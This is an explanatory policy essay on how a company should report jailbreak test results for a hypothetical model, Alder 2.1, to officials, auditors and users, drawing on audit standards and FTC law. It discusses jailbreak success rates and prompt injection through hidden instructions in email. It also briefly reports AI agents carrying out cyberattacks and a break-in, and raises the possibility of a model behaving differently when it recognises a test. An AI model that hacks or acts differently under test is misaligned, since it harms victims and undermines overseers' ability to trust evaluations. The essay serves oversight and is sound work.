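| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth: would be 0 | Universality: lowest |
| How long a task can it unlock? | No separate axis | Depth: lowest |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization: would be high | No separate axis |
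| How many people can get it? | Discoverability: would be the maximum | Diffusion: highest |
| Overall | CJS-0 | Left to the official's judgement |

Both proposals treat this prompt as trivial. If it worked on every flaw in the practice website, and free tools could find all of those flaws too, it would still be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale unless reviewers used their discretion, but its universality would rise on CNAS's. An official would want to know that the prompt worked so widely, because a method that unlocks many easy tasks may also unlock harder ones. The argument over Amazon's finding centred on that possibility. But CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining its axes, so two officials could reach different conclusions about the same jailbreak.

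A developer can reasonably draft such a scale. Anthropic knows how its classifiers fail, had no agreed alternative to use, and asked for criticism. The rule against lowering a level also makes a bad result harder to play down.

But that rule applies only after someone has scored the four axes, and each score involves judgement. Capability gain depends on which other tools the scorer compares the model with. Anthropic's own example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. That makes sense for a single flaw, but it also means that each time companies release more capable models, jailbreaks of existing ones score as less severe, even if attackers as a group can do more damage than before. Because the scale measures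 only what one jailbreak adds, a regulator also needs a measure of the total damage attackers can do.

The developer also gains from choosing where the top severity level starts. When Anthropic reported no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, it was using a category it had helped define. It would be better for developers to propose the axes and for someone else to set the thresholds and score the cases. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government isn't neutral either, as the June dispute showed, so it should publish its scores and reasons when it is safe to do so.

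CNAS wants the response to a jailbreak to match its severity. The options range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard repairs and user identity checks in between. If officials agree in advance which severity calls for which response, a company can tell them on the first day how severe it thinks a new jailbreak is.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

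Before scoring anything, an official has to work out which claims a company's test supports. Stanford HAI's brief for policymakers distinguishes things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A test can directly measure an attack success rate, but "robustness" is an abstract quality.

The brief's main example is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and it gives little support to the claim that the model can reason like a graduate. The brief calls its own ratings subjective, and it concentrates on what models can do, though its method is meant to cover claims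 about risk as well. Its five questions about validity fit Alder easily:

| Stanford's question | Alder's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | No. It covers hacking requests in English, using known methods. |
| Does it agree with an established standard? | Unknown. The company hasn't compared it with one. |
| Does it measure what it is meant to measure? | Partly. The grader misses about a fifth of successes. |
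| Does the result hold in other settings? | Unknown. The company hasn't compared the test with everyday use. |
| What happens when people rely on the result? | An official who takes 0.4% as the rate for all misuse could leave other dangers unexamined. |

The brief notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. It recommends that, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare, developers state which claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence for them. For a robustness claim, the base claim already includes most of this.

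### Mistakes that officials and companies make

No company can show that it has met a demand for zero failures, though officials may be tempted to make one, especially after a report like GAO's. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested that report and plans hearings in January 2027, called the threat "no longer theoretical". Even an average of one success in 50,000 monthly attempts is a rate of 0.002%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher would take about 150,000 test attempts without a success, 50 times as many as Alder's company made. If none of the company's 3,000 attempts had succeeded, that result would still have been consistent with 50 successes a month.

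Demanding zero failures also rewards companies that test badly, because the easiest way to report none is to stop looking. An official can instead ask for an upper limit on the failure rate, the size of the test behind it, and the time the company takes to notice and fix a failure.

Readers can also mistake a government test for approval, as happened with Fable 5's new safeguards. A company that mentions such a test should therefore give the result. Readers can make the same mistake about legal compliance. A company can satisfy California's reporting rule by putting the required information in its system card. If it then advertises that Alder "complies with California's AI safety law", many customers will believe that the state has examined the model and found it safe.

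Companies may tell officials less than they should. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its experimental AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state alleges the company stonewalled its investigations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53.

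A company can also tell officials something more alarming than it tells the public. Suppose Alder's company wants strict rules that a smaller rival couldn't afford to meet. It tells customers that the safeguards stopped 99.6% of attacks in testing, and tells officials that "up to 350 hackers a month" could get help from a model like this. Both statements are based on the same 12 successes, but the one for officials presents the top of a range as the estimate and counts each success as a different hacker. An official can catch this by asking for the customers' version too and checking whether both come from the same base claim.

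A company may properly give officials more detail than it gives the public. California lets a company redact its published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, among other reasons, but the company must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years.

### The regulator's version

Alder's company could send officials this:

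> In tests that ended on 23 October 2026, Alder 2.1 with its classifier on gave prohibited hacking help in 12 of 3,000 attempts (0.4%). We estimate that people make 50,000 prohibited attempts a month. If these resemble our test, about 200 succeed (95% interval about 105 to 350). Our best estimate is about 250, with a range of roughly 100 to 500, after allowing for clustering and for successes our grader missed. The true number could be lower, because many real attempts are cruder than ours, or several times higher, if attackers share what works. We have not checked whether Alder behaves differently in everyday use. Twenty experts with 30 hours each found no method that works on most requests, but up to about 14% of such experts might succeed in that time, and more patient attackers may do better. We tested only hacking requests in English and graded each answer separately. We have not compared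 the 12 successful answers with what other models or free tools provide, or measured how much time they would save an attacker. We cannot identify a trend from one test, so we will repeat it every three months. We will notify you within 72 hours if we learn of a method that works on most requests, or if we detect more than 100 successes in a month. If we cannot block such a method within seven days, we will suspend the affected features. These figures expire on 23 April 2027, or earlier if we change the model, the classifier or its setting, or if anyone publishes a working jailbreak. The full claim is at [link]. Your staff may examine the 12 answers in confidence.

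The base claim doesn't include the traffic estimate or the promises, so the company should add them to it before sending this version. The trigger of 100 is well below the estimate of 250 because the company will notice only some of the successes. If it usually catches a fifth of them, it would expect to see about 50 in a normal month, and 100 would suggest that the real number had doubled. The company should check what share it catches and adjust the trigger accordingly.

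The claim to regulators omits the nine weak requests because an official can't limit how often a customer retries. The warning that the number could be several times higher covers their effect.

The claim's weakest part is that it doesn't compare Alder with other tools. If free tools give the same help just as quickly in all 12 cases, an official might reasonably do nothing, but two answers that only Alder could give might justify restricting it. A security expert could probably check all 12 answers against other tools within a few days, so the company should have this done before asking a regulator to decide.

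## Stating the claim to auditors

An auditor tests the company's claim and then publishes its own claim about the result. Many readers will see only the auditor's claim, which people can overstate as easily as the company's. Suppose an auditor confirms that Alder's log shows 12 successes in 3,000 attempts, and the company then advertises Alder as "independently audited". Customers may believe that the auditor attacked Alder and couldn't break it.

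METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had to correct a similar impression. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

### What the company owes the auditor

The auditor first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which has no agreed measure. Jailbreaks are easier to measure, because an auditor can count them. Even so, the first part of Alder's base claim is that the model "refuses most requests", which would still be true if 49% of attacks succeeded.

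Owotogbe and colleagues also require a robustness claim to state an acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass. Alder's base claim has none. If the company decided before testing to accept a success rate below 1%, it should add that limit to the base claim and tell the auditor when it made that decision, because a company that picks its limit after seeing the results can always pass.

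The auditor also needs the raw results, including those the company threw away. Suppose the classifier crashed on 12 October, and the company discarded the 200 attempts it had made during the crash, 30 of which had succeeded, and reran them later. Discarding them was fair, since the claim covers Alder only with the classifier running. But the auditor has to check that the crash was the real reason.

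The discarded attempts also show a 15% success rate without the classifier, compared with 0.4% with it. If the classifier were down 1% of the time for customers, the overall rate would rise to about 0.55%, and an attacker who could tell when it was down would succeed far more often.

An auditor who can only send requests to Alder has what Owotogbe and colleagues call black-box access, and would never learn about the crash. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. Alder's auditor most needs "outside-the-box" access, which covers development records, code and internal test results.

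The company should also list the evidence against its claim, including anything it has seen since release, because it knows where the weak points are. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the evidence included the observed behaviour of deployed models as well as test results. Finally, the company should list what it is withholding and why, so that the auditor can decide whether they can still reach a conclusion without it.

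### The safety case

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out this material in a safety case, which connects the claim to the evidence with an explicit argument. Stein-Perlman found that AI companies' reports lacked this argument. To write a safety case, the company splits its main claim into smaller claims until, for each one, it either has evidence that could settle it or finds that it has none.

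Suppose Alder's company wants to claim that "as customers use it, Alder 2.1 gives prohibited hacking help in fewer than 1% of attempts that use known methods in English". It would need all four of these smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The success rate under test conditions is below 1% | 12 successes in 3,000 attempts, and a check in which the grader caught 40 of 50 harmful answers | A step in the argument |
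| Real attackers who use known methods resemble the test | How the company chose the 300 requests | A comparison with real attempts |
| Customers use the system that the company tested | Release records | How often the classifier is down |
| Alder behaves the same way outside tests | None | All of it |

For the first row, the company argues that the rate is below 1% because 12 in 3,000 is 0.4% and even the top of the 95% interval is only 0.70%. But the log records only what the grader counted, so the company also has to show that this count reflects what Alder did.

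Allowing for clustered successes raises the top of the interval to about 0.8%. Dividing by the grader's 80% catch rate raises it to 1.0%. If the catch rate is 66%, the lowest plausible figure, the top is 1.2%. The claim is probably true, since the best estimate is still 0.5%, but the test doesn't establish it.

The company could repair this branch by making another 3,000 attempts on 300 new requests. If those attempts succeeded at the same rate, the top of the interval would fall to just over 0.8%, assuming the 80% catch rate is right. Or it could claim "fewer than 1.5%" and admit that it chose this limit after seeing the results. The last row is harder to fix because the company has no evidence about behaviour outside tests. It has to gather that evidence or restrict the main claim to test conditions.

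METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found a similar gap in a real risk report. In May it concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample size, framing and coarse questions limited it, and because earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. This criticism does not show that the conclusion was false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its criticism does not extend to every Anthropic model.

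A reviewer can also accept the main claim and doubt a smaller one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The summary "METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low" would be true, but it would omit the possible threshold crossing, which a regulator would most want to know about.

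A safety case doesn't help much if everyone involved has already decided the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The independent adviser signed off the safety case without checking it properly.

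### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to check claims other than a company's past accounts, limits auditors to two levels of assurance. Assurance is an independent examiner's stated confidence in someone else's claim.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work required | Enough to give readers meaningful confidence | Enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low |
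| Wording permitted | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong | "In our opinion", the claim is right in all material respects |
| What this might involve for Alder | Checking the log and rerunning 300 attempts | Writing new requests, making thousands of attempts, and having people check the grading |

Reasonable assurance is high but never absolute. An auditor who gives limited assurance must tell readers that it is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

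The numbers for Alder show why the wording has to differ. Suppose the auditor reruns one attempt on each of the 300 requests and none succeeds. If the true rate were 2%, that would happen only about once in 400 audits, so the rerun would almost certainly expose a badly false claim. But it would happen about 9% of the time if the rate were 0.8%, twice what the company reported, and about 30% of the time at the reported 0.4%. The auditor can honestly write that nothing came to light, but has no basis for an opinion that 0.4% is right.

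To check the grader, the auditor would do better to have people read the 78 answers marked safe on the nine weak requests than a random sample of all answers marked safe. Missed successes are most likely on those nine requests, and a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none of the few that the grader missed.

### What readers think an audit promises

Accounting researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. Auditors offer only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material errors or fraud. Epstein and Geiger (1994) surveyed American investors for *Investor Views of Audit Assurance* and found that about 47% wanted absolute assurance about errors and more than 70% wanted it about fraud.

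Readers are only partly to blame for the gap. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, Porter (1993) surveyed auditors and other groups in New Zealand about the duties auditors have and ought to have. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 16% to auditors failing to do what existing rules required, and 50% to duties that people could reasonably expect but the rules didn't impose. So even if clearer wording corrected every unreasonable expectation, about two thirds of the gap would remain.

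Both studies are decades old and concern company accounts. The gap may well be wider for AI audits, because there is no established standard for what an auditor of an AI model has to do. Someone who reads that a firm "audited" Alder can't know whether the firm spent a day on the log or three months attacking the model. The auditor should describe its work beside its conclusion, and could run the back-translation check on its own statement before publishing it.

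### Standards proposed for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the proposal was published, and the proposal recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor must use more non-public information, rely less on what the company says, and examine risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.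 At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

At AAL-1, Alder's auditor would have to trust that the log is complete. If the company had run the whole test five times and shown only the best run, the auditor might not find out. The auditor should disclose this limitation in the statement.

An assurance level describes how much confidence customers can place in an auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a company that advertises "audited to AAL-2" without stating the conclusion hasn't told customers whether it passed.

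Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected. Under their plan, the company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain business from the plan. Auditors would have to disclose this kind of tie under the plan, but it isn't an argument against the plan itself.

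The 44 requirements from Owotogbe and colleagues are closer to the Alder case because they concern robustness alone. Their 16 categories include test conditions, scope, trade-offs with other qualities, and when to re-examine a conclusion. Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their 5,504 ratings. But it is easy to agree that an audit should define its scope, and nobody has yet shown that following these requirements makes a real audit better.

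### Who gets access and what they may publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval, as Boero also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Neely adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

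METR published its review of the August risk report on 5 November. For that review, Anthropic had broader rights and could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR published a second assessment that day on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

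The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to share the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So even a parliamentary committee has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. White also repeated the estimate of "around twice the rate" but left out the range from 1.3 to 3, so within a month METR's claim was being repeated with less of its uncertainty.

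Redaction does less damage when the auditor explains how much it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

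These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. METR is also free to publish, which answers part of the objection, but it has no power to make Anthropic act.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face. He also wrote that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter, the three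 said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied, without giving details, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from this whether anyone broke a rule. But other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, and an auditor can't easily detect what staff are afraid to mention. Before the audit starts, Alder's company can reduce the problem by writing down what its staff may tell the auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

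### The auditor's version

The company could send its auditor this, with the files attached:

> We ask you to test our claim that, under our test conditions and with its classifier at the release setting, Alder 2.1 gives prohibited hacking help in fewer than 1.5% of attempts. We set a limit of 1% before testing and chose 1.5% afterwards. Our results do not establish the 1% limit. We made 3,000 attempts in English with known jailbreaks, 10 on each of 300 requests. An automatic grader counted 12 successes (0.4%), on nine requests. The grader caught 40 of 50 harmful answers in a separate check, but we have not measured how often it wrongly counts a success. We discarded and reran 200 attempts made on 12 October while the classifier was down. Thirty of the discarded attempts had succeeded. Twenty experts with 30 hours each found no method that works on more than half of the requests. We have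 not checked whether Alder behaves differently when it recognises a test, and we do not know how often the classifier fails in customers' use. We attach the full log, every answer except the 12 successful ones, the grader's settings and the experts' notes. You may read the 12 successful prompts and answers at our office. We are withholding the classifier's training data for commercial reasons. Our staff may answer any question about the tests, and we will not penalise them for doing so. You may publish your conclusion, and a list of what we withheld, without our approval. Testing ended on 23 October 2026. The claim expires on 23 April 2027, or earlier if we change the model, the classifier or its setting, or if anyone publishes a working jailbreak.

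The company volunteers the failed 1% limit and the crash because an auditor who discovered either one independently would have reason to doubt everything else. It leaves out the estimate of 50,000 attempts a month that it gave to regulators, since the auditor isn't testing that number.

Suppose the auditor checks the log, reruns 300 attempts without a success, and has people read all 90 answers on the nine weak requests without finding anything that changes the picture. With limited assurance, it may then publish this sentence:

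> Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Alder 2.1 gives prohibited hacking help in 1.5% or more of attempts under the company's October 2026 test conditions, with its classifier running.

The description of the work should follow immediately:

> We checked the company's log, reran 300 of its 3,000 attempts, and read all 90 answers on the nine requests where attacks had succeeded. This gives substantially less assurance than a full examination would. The company chose the 1.5% limit after seeing its results. We relied on the company to give us a complete log. We did not look for new jailbreaks or examine how Alder behaves in everyday use, and we have not judged whether it is safe enough to sell. The company withheld the classifier's training data, which we did not need for this conclusion. Our conclusion expires when the company's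 claim expires.

The sentence omits the 20 experts because their failure to find a universal jailbreak is a separate claim, which auditors would need to examine on its own.

The company will want a shorter statement for its website. It can accurately say, "An auditor checked our October hacking test and found nothing to suggest that 1.5% or more of attempts succeed under those conditions." Saying "An auditor confirmed that fewer than 1.5% of attacks succeed" would be inaccurate because it omits the test conditions, and because "confirmed" implies reasonable assurance when the auditor gave only limited assurance.

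## Stating the claim to customers and users

Most people who use Alder will see only a sentence or two on a sign-up page, and never the log, the base claim or the auditor's statement. When they read it, they will usually be deciding something that the October test did not measure.

Suppose another company builds a personal assistant on Alder and asks new users to connect an email account and a payment card. Those users want to know whether the assistant could leak their messages or spend their money. The 0.4% figure doesn't help them, because it measures how often people who wanted hacking help got some. Signing up doesn't change a person's exposure to those hackers.

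The danger in connecting the accounts is prompt injection, because anyone who knows the user's address can send the assistant an email with hidden instructions. This user needs a figure like Gray Swan's estimate of how often such attacks succeed against GPT-6 Astra, but Alder's company has never run such a test.

A short version for users therefore has to cover what can go wrong for them, how often it happens, and what they can do about it. If the company doesn't know how often, it should say so, because the user can still limit the damage. The advice also has to be realistic. Approving each payment is sensible but won't catch everything, whereas a spending limit at the bank still works even if an attacker has completely fooled the assistant.

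### What readers make of a number

A percentage can be correct and still mislead people who don't know what it is a percentage of. In "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow", Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. Most people in New York chose that answer, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

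Someone who reads "Alder gives prohibited help 0.4% of the time" could take that to mean 0.4% of users, conversations or days. "About 4 in every 1,000 attempts" at least makes clear what is being counted.

Gigerenzer is better known for arguing that people reason more accurately with frequencies than with percentages. The evidence for this is good when people have to combine several numbers. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The doctors were right 10% of the time when the problem gave percentages and 46% of the time when it gave counts of patients.

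Frequencies have no clear advantage over percentages for stating a single rate. *Communicating data about the benefits and harms of treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011), a randomized trial of 2,944 American adults, found that people understood drug data slightly better as percentages than as frequencies. Frequencies may have an advantage for rates below 1%, though. In *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 1997), only about 20% of the women surveyed could convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1%. Alder's company can avoid choosing between the formats by printing "about 4 in every 1,000 attempts (0.4%)".

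It also has to choose whether to report failures or successes. "Alder blocked 99.6% of attacks" and "0.4% of attacks got through" describe the same test, but the first sounds better. *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) found the same effect with minced beef. People rated it more favourably when the label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat", though the difference shrank once they had tasted it.

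Telling people that a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source in experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020). This is relevant to companies, which may worry that they will lose trust by admitting uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, some read it with a numerical range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

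This suggests that customers would lose less trust in Alder's company if it said "probably between 1 and 8 in every 1,000" than if it said "the true figure may vary". But the experiments used facts on subjects such as unemployment and climate, from sources that weren't selling anything. They also tested the effect of stating uncertainty, not of giving bad news. A customer who learns that 12 attacks succeeded may trust Alder less, and that could be reasonable.

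Numbers about an AI system also change how much people rely on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model was before letting them use its predictions. People trusted the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, but the effect was smaller after they had seen how well the model performed.

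Without a stated rate, people judge a chatbot partly by how it writes. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Giving sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

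All three studies concern whether answers are correct, which users can sometimes check. Users can't see a stranger jailbreaking Alder in another conversation, so their own experience won't correct an inflated robustness figure. Months of good answers may even seem to confirm it.

### When US law calls a claim deceptive

In the United States, a claim can be illegal even if every sentence in it is true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what that consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It restated the test in the Federal Register (2016), adding that it considers the "net impression" an advertisement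 conveys.

If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement offering a cure to terminally ill people by how it affects them. "Twenty experts found no universal jailbreak in 600 hours" might therefore be acceptable in a document for security engineers but deceptive on a sign-up page.

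If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But the seller isn't liable for every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, selling Danish pastry baked in America isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

Several of the FTC's rules limit how much a company can repair with small print:

- Accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.
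- Routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.
- A company that attracts a buyer through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later.

So a link to the base claim doesn't excuse a misleading sentence next to it. But the law doesn't require the company to print everything. An omission is deceptive only if the missing information was needed to keep the claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. This is close to the ethical test that a short version should include anything that would change its reader's decision.

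Slogans are harder to judge. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. But when a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the defence that this was mere exaggeration, because the rest of the advertisement made similar claims and the phrase made them more believable. Similarly, "AI you can trust" might be harmless alone but could mislead customers when it appears beside a list of security tests.

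The FTC treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. It says another agency's finding about a product may also be material, so a company that advertises a government test of its model should expect customers to care about the result.

Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it, as the FTC reaffirms in its policy on substantiation. The standard is higher for claims about a product's safety features. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser making such a claim must possess and rely on "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Alder's company could probably defend "12 of 3,000 attempts succeeded in our test", but it would struggle to defend "Alder blocks more than 99% of attacks", because a reasonable reader would take that to include attacks in everyday use. The company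 hasn't studied those, and doing so after the FTC asks would be too late.

The FTC is slower to act when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because the seller has to keep customers happy. That reasoning barely applies to robustness, which customers can hardly judge.

### Claims that went further than the evidence

Authorities and researchers have examined several claims about AI products that resemble robustness claims, though none concerns jailbreaks. Pieces Technologies, which summarises hospital records, and LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, made claims about accuracy. Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, and Workado, which sells software for spotting AI-written text, made claims about detection.

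The attorney general of Texas investigated Pieces, and the FTC brought the cases against Evolv and Workado. Academics scrutinized LexisNexis's claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to leading research tools and counted hallucinations, which they defined as answers that were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them.

| Company | Claim | Evidence | Outcome |
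| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces Technologies | A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement in September 2024, without a fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing. |
| Evolv | Its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | The FTC alleged that they missed some weapons and flagged items such as laptops | Settlement in November 2024. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. |
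| Workado | Its detector is 98% accurate | The FTC alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing | An order in 2025 to stop making unsupported claims and notify customers |
| LexisNexis | Its linked legal citations are "hallucination-free" | Magesh and colleagues counted hallucinations in about one answer in six | LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not perfect answers. |

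Evolv is the closest to a robustness case, because a person carrying a weapon wants to get past the scanner, just as an attacker wants to get past a classifier. Its scanners also have the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. In 2022 a student was stabbed at a school where Evolv's system had missed a seven-inch knife. According to the FTC, the school then made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Claims about AI safeguards therefore need to include a false-alarm rate.

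The Pieces settlement requires the company, if it advertises a measure such as its hallucination rate, to explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Left undefined, "severe" can make a claim as unclear as "universal" does. By the rule of three, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations before it could claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

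The FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector as built for all sorts of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when its model was trained to classify academic text. If Alder's company advertised its English results to Spanish speakers, it would be making the same kind of overly broad claim, though nobody knows whether the drop in performance would be as large.

LexisNexis's claim shows how readers can take a narrow promise for a broader one. A lawyer who sees "hallucination-free" on a research tool may well expect correct answers, but an answer that links to a real case can still misdescribe it. The study's definition of hallucination is also broad, so the researchers and the company were partly counting different things. Thomson Reuters, whose Westlaw tool hallucinated on about a third of the questions, said its own testing showed about 90% accuracy, based on how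 customers used the product. Its objection is fair, since researchers may ask harder questions than customers do, but outsiders can't assess a company's internal figure without seeing the test.

Robustness claims need more caution than any of these in one respect, because they can go out of date suddenly. Accuracy errors happen without anyone trying to cause them, so last month's error rate is a fairly good guide to next month's if the product and its users stay the same. But a jailbreak rate can jump within a day if someone publishes a method that works, so even a one-sentence claim about Alder should include the test date.

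### The lawsuits and the FTC inquiry of 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, in violation of state consumer protection laws. The states still have to prove these allegations.

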